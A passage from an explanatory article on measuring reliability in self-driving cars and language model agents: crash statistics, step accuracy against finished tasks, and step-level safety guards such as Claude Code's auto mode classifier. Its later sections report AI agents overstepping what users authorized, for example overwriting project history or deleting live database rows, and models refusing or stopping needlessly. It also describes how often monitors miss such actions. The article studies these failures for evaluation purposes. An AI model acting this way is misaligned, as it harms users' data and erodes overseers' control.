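- **Hard braking.** During testing on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour, the car brakes harder than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 meters per second of speed, or about 7 miles per hour.
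- **Crashes.** Companies must report these in the federal format, whether the car is in testing or in commercial service.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that some provisions took effect immediately and others would follow over the coming months. Police can issue notices for traffic violations by driverless cars.

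The new measures fix some of the old problems. The braking threshold is the same for every company and doesn't depend on how cautious the driver is. Immobilization reports include some of the consequences, so readers can now tell a car that blocks an ambulance for twenty minutes from one that blocks an empty street for two. The reports on immobilizations and system failures also cover commercial service.

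The new reports may, however, miss bad decisions made by software that is working normally, as in the four right turns in Waymo's simulations. If a test driver prevents such a collision by steering gently away, the takeover may not count as a system failure, and no hard braking occurs. The old rule would have required a report if the takeover was needed for safety. A count of hard braking is also ambiguous, because a car may brake hard to avoid someone else's mistake or because it has misread a shadow. The reports must state what kind of object triggered the braking, which should help distinguish the two.

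### How many miles without a failure are enough

Suppose that a company could avoid all these problems by letting its cars drive without anyone to intervene, and that nothing went wrong. How much would this prove? Let each of n independent trials fail with probability p. The chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)^n. A 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance is only 5%, because any larger p would make a clean record even less likely:

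(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the *rule of three*. An agent that completes 100 runs without a failure could still have a failure rate of about 3%. NVIDIA's 10 miles of highway driving without an intervention rule out only intervention rates above about 0.3 per mile, or one every 3.3 miles.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, applies the same calculation to traffic deaths. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of self-driving cars would need to drive 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about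 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show the same for injuries.

A fleet with no deaths is the best case. After one death, the 95% upper limit rises from about 3/n to 4.7/n, and the fleet would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim. Measuring a death rate takes many more miles than setting a limit on it. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

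The rule also assumes that every trial carries the same risk and that failures are independent. Neither assumption holds exactly for a fleet that gets new software every few weeks or months and drives in new places. Failures can share a cause. During a blackout in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, many traffic signals went dark, and the State Assembly's paper reports that Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Millions of earlier miles driven with working signals would have revealed little about that risk. For the same reason, 10 agent runs of 100 steps each are not 1,000 independent trials if one early misunderstanding can spoil a whole run.

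Miles driven with a safety driver cannot simply go into the formula either, because they show how serious the failures of the car and driver together are, and the driver may have prevented the failures that matter.

### Crash rates without a safety driver

Fleets with nobody behind the wheel avoid that problem, because no safety driver can cut the run short before a crash. The largest body of evidence comes from Waymo's *Safety Impact*, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. It compares Waymo's crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas:

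| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row is based on very few crashes. Waymo puts the reduction at 55 crashes, which implies that its cars had about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. But even if that low count was partly luck and the true expected number was 9, the reduction would still be about 84%.

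Human drivers do not report all their crashes, so Waymo raised the human injury rate, assuming that 32% go unreported. Without this correction, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate. Waymo also adjusted the human rates to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most and excluded freeways from the human figures.

Insurance claims offer a partial check, since they do not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers overall, and bodily injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with recent cars with modern driver assistance, they were 86% and 90% lower. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) also cites an earlier study of 7.1 million Waymo miles, which found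 an 80% lower rate of injury crashes. That is close to the current figure, although Waymo has since driven nearly forty times as far and changed some of its methods.

The improvement varies widely by crash type. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 for human drivers, and rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. In the 2019 data, other drivers caused almost all rear-end contacts by hitting the Waymo car from behind. But a car that brakes unexpectedly can contribute to such a crash, which is one reason to collect data on hard braking.

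Waymo's disengagements seem to be a poor guide to its crashes when compared with these rates. Its California test cars had about 52 disengagements per million miles in the last reporting year, almost 80 times the driverless fleet's rate of injury crashes. The two figures come from different miles and probably different software versions, so the ratio is only rough. Still, it suggests that most takeovers did not prevent an injury, as Waymo's simulations had indicated in 2020.

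These results apply to one company's cars on the roads where it chose to operate. According to Quartz (2026), analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Driverless cars can also get advice from remote staff, so the crash rates reflect the whole service, not just the software's decisions.

The evidence on deaths is still limited. Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles is almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock called for, but their figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo's table combines deaths with serious injuries. Across all companies, the federal regulator had received reports of two deaths in crashes involving autonomous vehicles between 2021 and June 2026, according to the State Assembly's paper. The national death rate also includes freeways and motorcycles, so it isn't the right benchmark for cars on city streets. If Waymo's death rate equaled the human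 average, the company would need more than 30 times its current mileage to measure that rate to within 20%.

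## Language model agents: step accuracy against finished tasks

Testing a language model agent on whole tasks costs far less than testing a car over millions of miles. Researchers can reset a simulated phone or a copy of some software after every run, so they can compare an agent's score on single steps with the share of tasks it finishes. The best-known claim about how the two relate predates most of these tests and is based on arithmetic.

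### LeCun's argument about long outputs

In March 2023, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that language models that write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time were "doomed". If each token has a small probability e of making the answer irreversibly wrong, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. With e at 0.1%, a 1,000-token answer would be correct 37% of the time and a 5,000-token answer 0.7% of the time.

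This is the p^T formula applied to tokens instead of actions. It relies on much the same assumptions that Sinha and colleagues made, that errors are independent and never corrected. But a model that writes a wrong figure on line 3 of a calculation may notice it on line 10 and start again. Many tokens also matter little, since a clumsy word rarely makes an answer wrong.

Experiments with addition are evidence against a fixed error rate per token. Models had to look up each number in a list and add the numbers together. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not reliably add more than six. DeepSeek-R1, a version that writes out its reasoning first, added more than 100. Writing more tokens made the answer more reliable, but with a fixed error rate per token it would have made the answer less reliable. GPT-5, the best model in the test, got sums of 2,176 numbers right at least 80% of the time.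 If its errors were independent and it never corrected one, it made at most about one error per 10,000 numbers.

LeCun's arithmetic is right, given its assumptions. But how errors behave over a long run is an open question, and assuming they are independent can also be too optimistic.

### Losing track of a running sum

Sinha and colleagues' main experiment spreads the additions over many turns. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number to each of many common five-letter words. Each turn names one word, and the model must look up its number and add it to the running total. If "apple" is 34 and "chair" is −12, the right answers are 34 after the first turn and 22 after the second. Each turn specifies the next step, so the model doesn't need to plan, and it needs no knowledge beyond the dictionary and addition.

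All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, Qwen3-32B, the best model in this experiment, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Its average accuracy over those turns was therefore at most about 95.5%. At a steady 99%, it would have taken 69 turns for more than half of its runs to contain a mistake.

The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy by this measure still fell as the run went on, so mistakes carried forward from earlier turns don't explain the whole drop.

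The two likely causes of the drop in accuracy were the length of the context, since models often do worse with a long one whatever it contains, and self-conditioning, the effect of a model's own earlier errors. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, any drop since the first turn had to come from the length of the context. Any further drop when they made a chosen share of the answers wrong had to come from those errors.

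They found both effects. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no wrong answers, so scale largely solved the first problem. But the same models got worse as the share of wrong answers in the history rose.

This result helps explain why real agents' errors cluster. Hard tasks alone could have produced the clusters that Rahman and colleagues found. In the running-sum experiment, the task stays the same and only the earlier answers change, so the earlier errors must make later ones more likely. An open-loop test can't detect this effect, because it gives the agent an expert's history at every step.

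Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched on did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern of earlier answers. The models also discard their reasoning after each turn, and their new reasoning does not refer back to earlier answers.

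For models without this mode, showing only the most recent turns helped a good deal. That works for a running sum, where only the last total matters, but not for an agent that still needs the instructions it was given at the start. Telling models to check their earlier work was less successful. Some Gemma models improved at first, then did worse because the checks filled their context.

It is less clear how much self-conditioning matters in ordinary agent work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that something similar occurred in 20% of failures on general assistant tasks, 33% on online shopping and 48% on household tasks in a text simulation. They looked for descriptions of agents repeating earlier mistakes, but an agent might also repeat a mistake because it doesn't know what else to try. The newest models in the study date from 2025,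 and current ones are considerably stronger, so the numbers of turns are out of date, but the method of editing the history would work just as well on a new model.

### A bound for agents that operate screens

A running sum has one right answer per turn. An agent that operates a phone usually has several good options, such as opening the settings through an icon or by swiping down from the top. A recording contains only the option that the person happened to choose. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, account for both this ambiguity and distribution shift in a lower limit on an agent's success:

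J ≥ 1 − H × C × (1 − M − η).

The terms are as follows:

- J is the probability that the agent finishes the task. In the bounds for imitation learning, J stood for a cost.
- H is the number of steps in a run, written T in those bounds.
- M is the open-loop score, the probability that the agent picks the recorded action, averaged over the recorded states.
- η is the probability, averaged over the same states, that the agent picks a different action that also advances the task.
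- C measures distribution shift. For each state, divide how often the agent reaches it by how often it occurs in the recordings. C is the largest of these ratios.

Since M + η is the agent's chance of a valid action, 1 − M − η is its true error rate on the recorded states. On the states it reaches itself, the error rate is at most C times as high. Multiplying that limit by H gives an upper limit on the chance of an invalid action anywhere in the run. The argument holds if every failed run contains at least one invalid action and every state the agent reaches also occurs in the recordings.

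Suppose H = 20, M = 0.95 and η = 0.03, so the true error rate is 2%. If the agent reaches the recorded states in the same proportions as the expert, C = 1 and the agent finishes at least 1 − 20 × 0.02 = 60% of its tasks. If some states are three times as common in the agent's runs as in the recordings, C = 3 and the lower bound is 1 − 20 × 3 × 0.02 = −20%, which guarantees nothing. The bound reaches zero at C = 2.5, even though the open-loop score is still 95%.

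The score can also rank two agents in the wrong order. A second agent might pick the recorded action 90% of the time and another valid action 9% of the time. Its true error rate is 1%, so with C = 1 it finishes at least 80% of its tasks, despite the lower score.

In practice, C is hard to keep small because the paper defines it by comparing the agent's states at each step with the recordings from all steps together. If each step in a 20-step task has its own screen, each screen makes up a twentieth of the recordings, and C is 20 even for an agent that copies the expert perfectly. Pooling the agent's states over all steps as well, as in the example above, avoids this problem, and the proof still works.

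A more serious difficulty is that an agent's state includes its history, so its first unusual action puts it in a state that no recording contains, and C has no finite value. The bound is also pessimistic, because it treats every invalid action as fatal. For these reasons, the bound is more useful for explaining why an open-loop score is misleading than for predicting a success rate.

### Phone agents offline and online

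Yang and colleagues also measured how closely the two kinds of score agree. They trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on single recorded steps, rewarding them for matching the recorded action. In some runs, they added a penalty, called KL regularization, that keeps the model's output probabilities close to their starting values. In theory, the penalty limits both C and η. They saved versions of each model during training and scored them on recorded steps from AndroidControl and on whole tasks in AndroidWorld, where the agent operates a working Android system for up to 20 steps.

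Across all the saved versions, the correlation between the two scores was 0.76. It was 0.89 for models trained with the penalty and 0.63 for those trained without it. The reported significance levels imply only about 14 saved versions in each group, so a gap of this size could easily be chance. Without the penalty, the training reward kept rising while the models got worse at both tests.

Their comparison of training methods for a single 3B model shows how far the scores can diverge:

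| Version of the model | Correct steps, AndroidControl | Finished tasks, AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.4% | 3.5% |
| Fine-tuned on recordings with written reasoning | 45.7% | 5.2% |
| Fine-tuned with and without reasoning | 45.5% | 11.3% |
| Same, with extra weight on the actions | 44.5% | 13.0% |
| Then reinforcement learning, no penalty | 49.8% | 21.7% |
| Then reinforcement learning, small penalty | 55.8% | 25.2% |
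| Small penalty, but trained and tested without reasoning | 48.7% | 12.2% |

Among the three fine-tuned versions, step accuracy fell slightly while the number of finished tasks more than doubled, from about 6 to 15 out of 115. These numbers are small, so luck may account for some of the rise. Removing the written reasoning from the best version lowered step accuracy by 7 points but halved the share of finished tasks. Reasoning probably helps most when the agent has left the usual path, and accuracy on the recorded steps does not measure that.

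Agents with higher open-loop scores still tend to finish more tasks. Yang and colleagues report both scores for 13 single-model agents, and the correlation between them is about 0.87. These agents range from nearly useless to fairly capable, which makes a relationship easier to see. Two agents with similar open-loop scores can still finish very different shares of tasks. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 46.5% of steps right and finished 7.8% of tasks, while Qwen3-VL-4B got 49.3% of steps right and finished 27.0%.

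### Fifteen steps on a desktop computer

*OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) improves the open-loop test by listing several acceptable actions at each step of 100 recorded tasks on Windows and macOS, so an agent that takes a different but valid route loses fewer points. In terms of the bound, this moves most of η into M. The paper compares this test with OSWorld-Verified, a set of several hundred tasks that agents carry out on a real operating system, with a limit of 15 steps per task.

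| Model | Correct steps, offline | Finished tasks, online |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.8% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0% | 4.4% |
| OpenAI CUA | 73.1% | 26.0% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2% | 24.3% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1% | 29.7% |

They report that online success is proportional to a power of step accuracy. The five pairs above suggest roughly the twelfth power. At that rate, raising step accuracy from 70% to 75% would more than double the number of finished tasks.

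If every task took twelve independent steps, the curve would have the same shape but be much lower. OpenCUA-32B, with a step accuracy of 79.1% in the open-loop test, would finish about 6% of its tasks (0.791^12), but it actually finished 29.7%. Evidently many of the errors in the open-loop test would not have made a real run fail, although the two sets of tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

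The evidence that step accuracy closely matches task completion is limited. Most of the apparent match comes from the two general-purpose models doing badly on both tests and the three specialists doing well on both. Among the specialists, OpenAI CUA and OpenCUA-7B rank in a different order on the two tests. The offline tasks come from the same collection as the OpenCUA models' training data, which probably raised those models' step scores.

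The 15-step limit also matters. Wang, Wang and colleagues expected the two scores to agree when agents have few steps, because they then have little chance to repair their mistakes. Claude 4 Sonnet and OpenCUA-32B finished similar shares of tasks within 15 steps (31.2% and 29.7%), but with a 50-step limit the gap was wider (43.9% and 34.1%). A test that restores the recorded state after every action cannot measure how well an agent uses the extra steps. Raising the limit from 50 to 100 steps helped hardly any of the agents, partly because they got stuck in loops or failed to notice their mistakes.

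Small differences early in a run can also change how it ends. One of the smaller OpenCUA models, with random sampling switched off, finished 20.1% of the tasks in a single attempt. When it tried every task 16 times, it finished 38.6% of them at least once. The starting conditions were almost identical each time, differing only in details such as the system date. In some tasks, an otherwise correct solution failed because the model didn't click "Save".

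### When agents do better online

*UItron* scored agents on both step accuracy and finished tasks, using nearly the same tasks in Chinese phone apps for each. The tasks averaged five recorded steps, so the table also gives the independence formula's prediction for five steps, which is the step accuracy to the fifth power.

| Model | Correct steps, offline | Predicted for five steps | Every step correct, offline | Finished tasks, online |
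|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.4% | 28% | 29.3% | 38.9% |
| UItron-7B | 82.7% | 39% | 40.5% | 44.4% |
| UItron-72B | 84.1% | 42% | 47.4% | 54.1% |

The formula comes close to the offline results, as it should, because one error in an open-loop test cannot cause another. When the agents acted for themselves, their task completion rate was 4 to 10 percentage points higher than in the offline test. They could recover from wrong taps and take routes that were not in the recording.

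Some of this gain may come from the choice of tasks as well as from grading by a language model. For the online evaluation, the researchers kept 86 of the 109 tasks and dropped the rest because login requirements and other failures made them impossible. Five-step tasks also give an agent little time to drift into unfamiliar states. Recovery can easily outweigh distribution shift in short tasks with back buttons, but it may not in tasks with fifty steps.

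### How success changes with task length

The most widely used measure of how models perform on long tasks comes from METR, which estimates how long each task takes a skilled person and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. From 2019 to 2024, this length doubled about every seven months. If the risk of an error is the same at every step, accuracy per step only has to rise from, say, 99% to 99.5% in seven months, and to 99.75% in the next seven, to produce that growth.

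Ord first thought that the risk of failure is constant during a task, but Hamilton found that it falls. The difference matters most to someone who needs an agent to be very reliable. If an agent finishes half of all tasks that take a person ten hours, a constant risk means it would finish 99% of tasks that take about nine minutes. With a declining risk (k = 0.6), it would reach 99% only on tasks of about half a minute. Both figures are only rough guides, because they extend the curves well beyond the success rates that METR can measure accurately.

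Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, deliberately varied task length. They wrote 396 tasks in three fields and ran ten open-weight models on each several times, for a total of 23,392 runs. The table gives averages over the ten models. The last three columns show a score from 0 to 1 that gives partial credit for unfinished tasks.

| Estimated human time | Tasks finished | Software | Web research | Documents |
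|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 5–30 minutes | 59.8% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 30–120 minutes | 50.5% | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 2 hours or more | 52.1% | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Scores on software tasks fell by half, while scores on document tasks barely changed, probably because the time a task takes a person is a poor measure of how many steps an agent needs. A document task that takes a person about an hour may need only 4 to 8 actions from an agent, whereas a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25.

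The figures in Khanal and colleagues' paper do not establish their conclusion that success falls faster than independent errors would predict. Qwen3 30B, for example, finished 75.8% of the shortest tasks and 22.2% of those lasting 30 to 120 minutes. Khanal and colleagues treat the longer tasks as four times as long as the shortest, which gives a predicted success rate of 0.758^4, or 33%. By their own definitions, however, the longer tasks take a person at least six times as long, so the predicted rate is at most 19%, which is below the actual result.

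For the strongest models, the decline is much slower than the formula predicts. DeepSeek V3 finished 92.9% of the shortest tasks and 79.8% of the longest, which take a person at least 24 times as long. With a constant risk of failure per minute of human time, it would have finished at most 17% of the longest tasks. That risk evidently falls as tasks get longer, in line with Hamilton's curve.

The point at which runs fail also suggests that accumulated errors explain only some of the failures. On the longest tasks, 25% of runs by GLM-4.5 Air ended before the model had completed the first part of the task, compared with 1% on the shortest. Khanal and colleagues take this as a sign that errors lead to more errors. But a run that fails so early has had little time to accumulate any, so long tasks may just be harder to start.

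A test on short tasks would have been a poor way to choose between these models. GLM-4.5 Air scored highest on the shortest tasks, at 94.9%, just ahead of MiniMax M2.5 at 93.9%. On the longest tasks, GLM-4.5 Air finished 66.7% and MiniMax M2.5 finished 82.8%. The researchers also switched off extended reasoning in the Qwen3 models, which may have made those models more prone to self-conditioning.

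Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, measure a task's length by its *intrinsic horizon*, the smallest number of useful actions with which a perfect agent could complete it. This measure doesn't depend on human speed or the agent's detours, so an agent that needs 50 attempts to click one button is failing at a short task. The researchers lengthened tasks by inserting steps that no agent could skip or by joining several tasks into one, then collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

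Researchers found that agents break down at different task lengths. An agent controlling a robot may move one colored block reliably but fail completely when the task takes three moves in order, while web agents can handle a similar number of steps. The kinds of failure also changed as tasks got longer, with most coming from bad plans or memory problems, such as forgetting a condition in the original instructions.

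A language model assigned the causes of failure, and the researchers checked its labels against expert labels on only 40 runs. The model agreed closely with the experts, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts agreed less with each other, at 0.61, so the boundaries between the categories are not sharp. The memory failures also have no easy fix. When Khanal and colleagues gave their agents a notebook for recording important observations, scores on long tasks fell or stayed the same for all ten models.

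Many single-step tests give the agent its plan, so they can easily miss bad planning. GUI-Libra-3B, one of the phone agents that Yang and colleagues trained, chose the right action 85.9% of the time when each step came with an instruction, such as "click the confirm button". When it had only the overall goal and had to work out the next step itself, its accuracy was 57.3%.

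## Language model agents: judging safety action by action

A *step-level guard* is a classifier that allows or blocks each action an agent proposes, before the action takes effect. It judges the states the agent actually reaches, but it decides on one action at a time. Whether it misses danger that builds up over several steps depends on how much of the run it reads before each decision.

When the expense-report agent is about to save bank details in the folder it has shared with an outside accountant, a guard needs the record of earlier steps to detect that the accountant would see them. An auditor who reads the log the next day can also discover this, but too late to stop the leak.

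AgentDoG-Step, the step-level guard in *AgentDoG2*, reads the history in this way. *AgentDoG2* compares it with other guards and general models on recorded steps from three benchmarks. The table shows some results for StepShield, which has 2,670 steps. The last column gives the lower of the share of unsafe actions blocked and the share of safe actions allowed.

| Guard | Correct decisions | Lower of the two shares |
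|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 97.9% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 98.3% | 58.3% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 85.4% | 84.9% |
| AgentDoG-Step 4B | 98.8% | 98.2% |

LlamaGuard and Qwen3Guard, which are designed for chat, blocked only about half of the unsafe actions, yet about 98% of their decisions were correct. Judging from the scores, only about 4% of the actions are unsafe, so a guard that allowed everything would be right about 96% of the time. GPT-6.1-Sol made more mistakes overall because it blocked many harmless actions, but it stopped at least 85% of the unsafe ones. On TS-Bench-ASB, the hardest of the three test sets, the lower share fell to 87.9% for AgentDoG-Step and 66.3% for GPT-6.1-Sol.

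### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its users to approve each command or file change. *Auto mode* replaces most of these requests with a step-level guard. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

1. Claude Code runs actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, without a check. It also edits files inside the project freely, because the user can review those edits later.
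2. Almost every other action goes to a classifier, which is itself a language model. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions so far, and makes a quick decision that errs on the side of blocking.
3. If the quick decision is to block, the classifier reasons through the case and decides again.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent learns why and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

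The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands, partly so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. When the engineers added the explanations and results, the classifier did worse on their test of real dangerous actions. When they gave it only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. A classifier therefore needs the user's requests, but giving it more history does not always improve its decisions.

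The first results, from March 2026, cover 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents and 52 real *overeager* actions, in which an agent tried to help but went beyond what its user had authorized. An employee had refused each overeager action, or someone had flagged it afterwards. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the overeager ones. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

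In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. A request to clean up a proposed code change, for example, does not authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history. Approval of one action also does not cover every similar action later in the session. Testing commands in isolation would not have revealed this weakness, because the classifier already identified deletions as dangerous, and whether the user had agreed to them depended on the rest of the run.

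The two error rates have very different effects over a whole session. If an agent sends 100 harmless actions to the classifier and the errors are independent, about a third of sessions will contain at least one wrong block. The agent usually only has to retry after a wrong block, so most users will hardly notice, but a harmful action that the classifier misses may delete something permanently.

The 17% miss rate applies only when an agent attempts something dangerous, so it doesn't measure how many sessions end in harm. If an agent makes one such attempt in every 1,000 sessions, auto mode would reduce the harm to about one session in 5,900. If an agent makes three attempts in a single session, the chance that at least one gets through is 43%, assuming the misses are independent. The real figure could be lower or higher, because a classifier that has misread the user's consent once may misread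 it again.

### Approving commands for hours

Auto mode can make mistakes and still be safer than the people it replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. They reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, so they do not approve everything without thinking. But a long series of mostly harmless commands gives them little reason to read each one.

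Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study to measure how well people notice a dangerous command. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, since only the text had changed. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
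|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. Adding a person to auto mode would have caught only six more, raising the total to 89.6%. The testers' catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's stayed level.

The decline means that a human reviewer's accuracy per step isn't constant over a session. Suppose a reviewer catches 17% of dangerous commands among the first 50 requests and 5% after that. If a dangerous command appeared at a random point in a session of 200 requests, the reviewer would have an 8% chance of catching it. A test that stopped after 50 requests would give a rate about twice as high, even if it used the same commands.

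The study probably underestimates how well careful reviewers perform. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own code is at risk. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, unlike many of the overeager actions in its earlier test. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

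Auto mode's own miss rate depends on the kind of danger:

| Dangerous actions in the test | Missed by auto mode |
|---|---|
| Overeager actions from real sessions | 17% |
| Commands planted in the study with testers | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because Anthropic improved auto mode between some of these tests, but the miss rate is highest for dangers that come from real work, where a guard has to separate helpful actions from unwanted ones. The improvements after the tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, came mainly from giving the classifier more information about its surroundings. For example, it can now check whether code is about to go to a public or private place, which the command alone may not show.

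### From commands to sessions

Anthropic also looked for actual harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using sessions from users who had agreed to let it analyze their data. A model rated how severe any harm was in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%.

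Both comparisons favor auto mode, but by different amounts. The testers missed dangerous commands nearly eight times as often as auto mode did, while serious harm was only 2.6 times as common in the flagged manual sessions. The study with testers measures how likely a reviewer is to stop a dangerous command once one appears. The session figures also depend on how often agents attempt dangerous actions, how many attempts a session contains and which sessions get flagged.

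Users chose their own mode, and those who preferred auto mode may have given their agents different work, which could have affected the session figures. Also, by June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, so some of the harm in manual sessions may have come from commands that nobody reviewed.

The percentages also don't show how common serious harm is across all sessions, because they are percentages of flagged sessions only. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, then 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions would be known to contain serious harm, so auto mode would have the higher rate instead of the lower one. There is no particular reason to expect flagging rates to differ in this way, but the comparison depends on them.

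### What happens after a block

Stopping a dangerous action doesn't complete the user's task. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) measured both blocked actions and completed tasks in simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. It compared agents that only called tools, agents that also planned their work, and agents whose actions had to pass a policy check. The check intercepted up to 94% of actions that broke the rules, but in most settings, agents finished fewer than 5% of their tasks without breaking a rule.

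Agents rarely recovered after a block. The better of the two models, GPT-OSS-20B, recovered 21% of the time on simpler tasks, while recovery on complex shop tasks was close to zero. If each recovery had an independent 21% chance, an agent would get past two blocks about 4% of the time. Most imitation training would not prepare an agent for this, because an expert who follows the rules leaves no examples of what to do after a block. The extra turns also made conversations more expensive.

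These results probably exaggerate the problem for current agents. The other model, GLM-4-9B, has 9 billion parameters, and both are much smaller than the leading models. Anthropic says that Claude usually finds a safer way to continue after auto mode blocks it. But a guard's interception rate does not show whether an agent finds another way or gives up.

An agent can be both safer and more useful. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models as agents in simulated workplaces, where another model played a person who pressed them to cut corners. The safer models generally got more done, perhaps because following a long set of instructions helps with both safety and finishing tasks. On a subset of 2,688 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved unsafely in 0.9% of runs and at least partly finished its task in 53.6%. Llama-3.3-70B behaved unsafely in 92.9% and at least partly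 finished its task in 16.5%. Sonnet did refuse or stop unnecessarily in 17% of runs, so some of its caution made it less useful.

### Good steps in failed runs

Another way to study long runs is to have people label every step and compare the labels with the outcome. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) did this for 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs by five models. Two trained annotators labeled each step as correct, neutral or incorrect, and agreed 89.1% of the time before settling their differences. The labels measure whether a step helps with the task, though a step that breaks a policy also counts as incorrect.

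| Tasks | Correct steps in failed runs | Correct steps in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several facts | 25.5% | 82.3% |
| Web research | 27.1% | 80.9% |
| Tool use over several turns | 64.3% | 91.8% |
| Customer service | 47.3% | 89.3% |

Nearly two thirds of the steps in failed tool-use runs were correct. Successful runs also contained mistakes, from 3.8% of steps in tool use to 14% on questions that need several facts. Fan and colleagues conclude that runs fail because local mistakes accumulate, not because of a single wrong action.

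Their labeling rule makes that conclusion less certain. Once an agent makes an error, annotators mark every later step that depends on it as incorrect, until the agent fixes the error or starts something unrelated. One misread date can therefore produce ten incorrect steps. If annotators had judged each step separately, the share of correct steps in failed runs would probably have been even higher. Neither rule is wrong, but a per-step score means little unless the reader knows which one the annotators used.

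A weak agent can also get a good step score by giving up. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, finished the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps. It often stopped early on difficult tasks, before it could make more mistakes. If steps were scored for safety, the same effect could make an agent that does very little look better than one that works carefully through a dangerous task.

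### Ten turns instead of four

Jia and colleagues tested directly whether longer runs are less safe. Their full benchmark has 1,072 scenarios in 16 categories of risk. People wrote seven scenarios for each category, and GPT-5.4 wrote the rest. In one scenario, an agent handles a building permit whose summary lists all inspections as passed, while the original records show a fire inspection still pending. The agent may read the records and draft a recommendation, but it must not close the permit.

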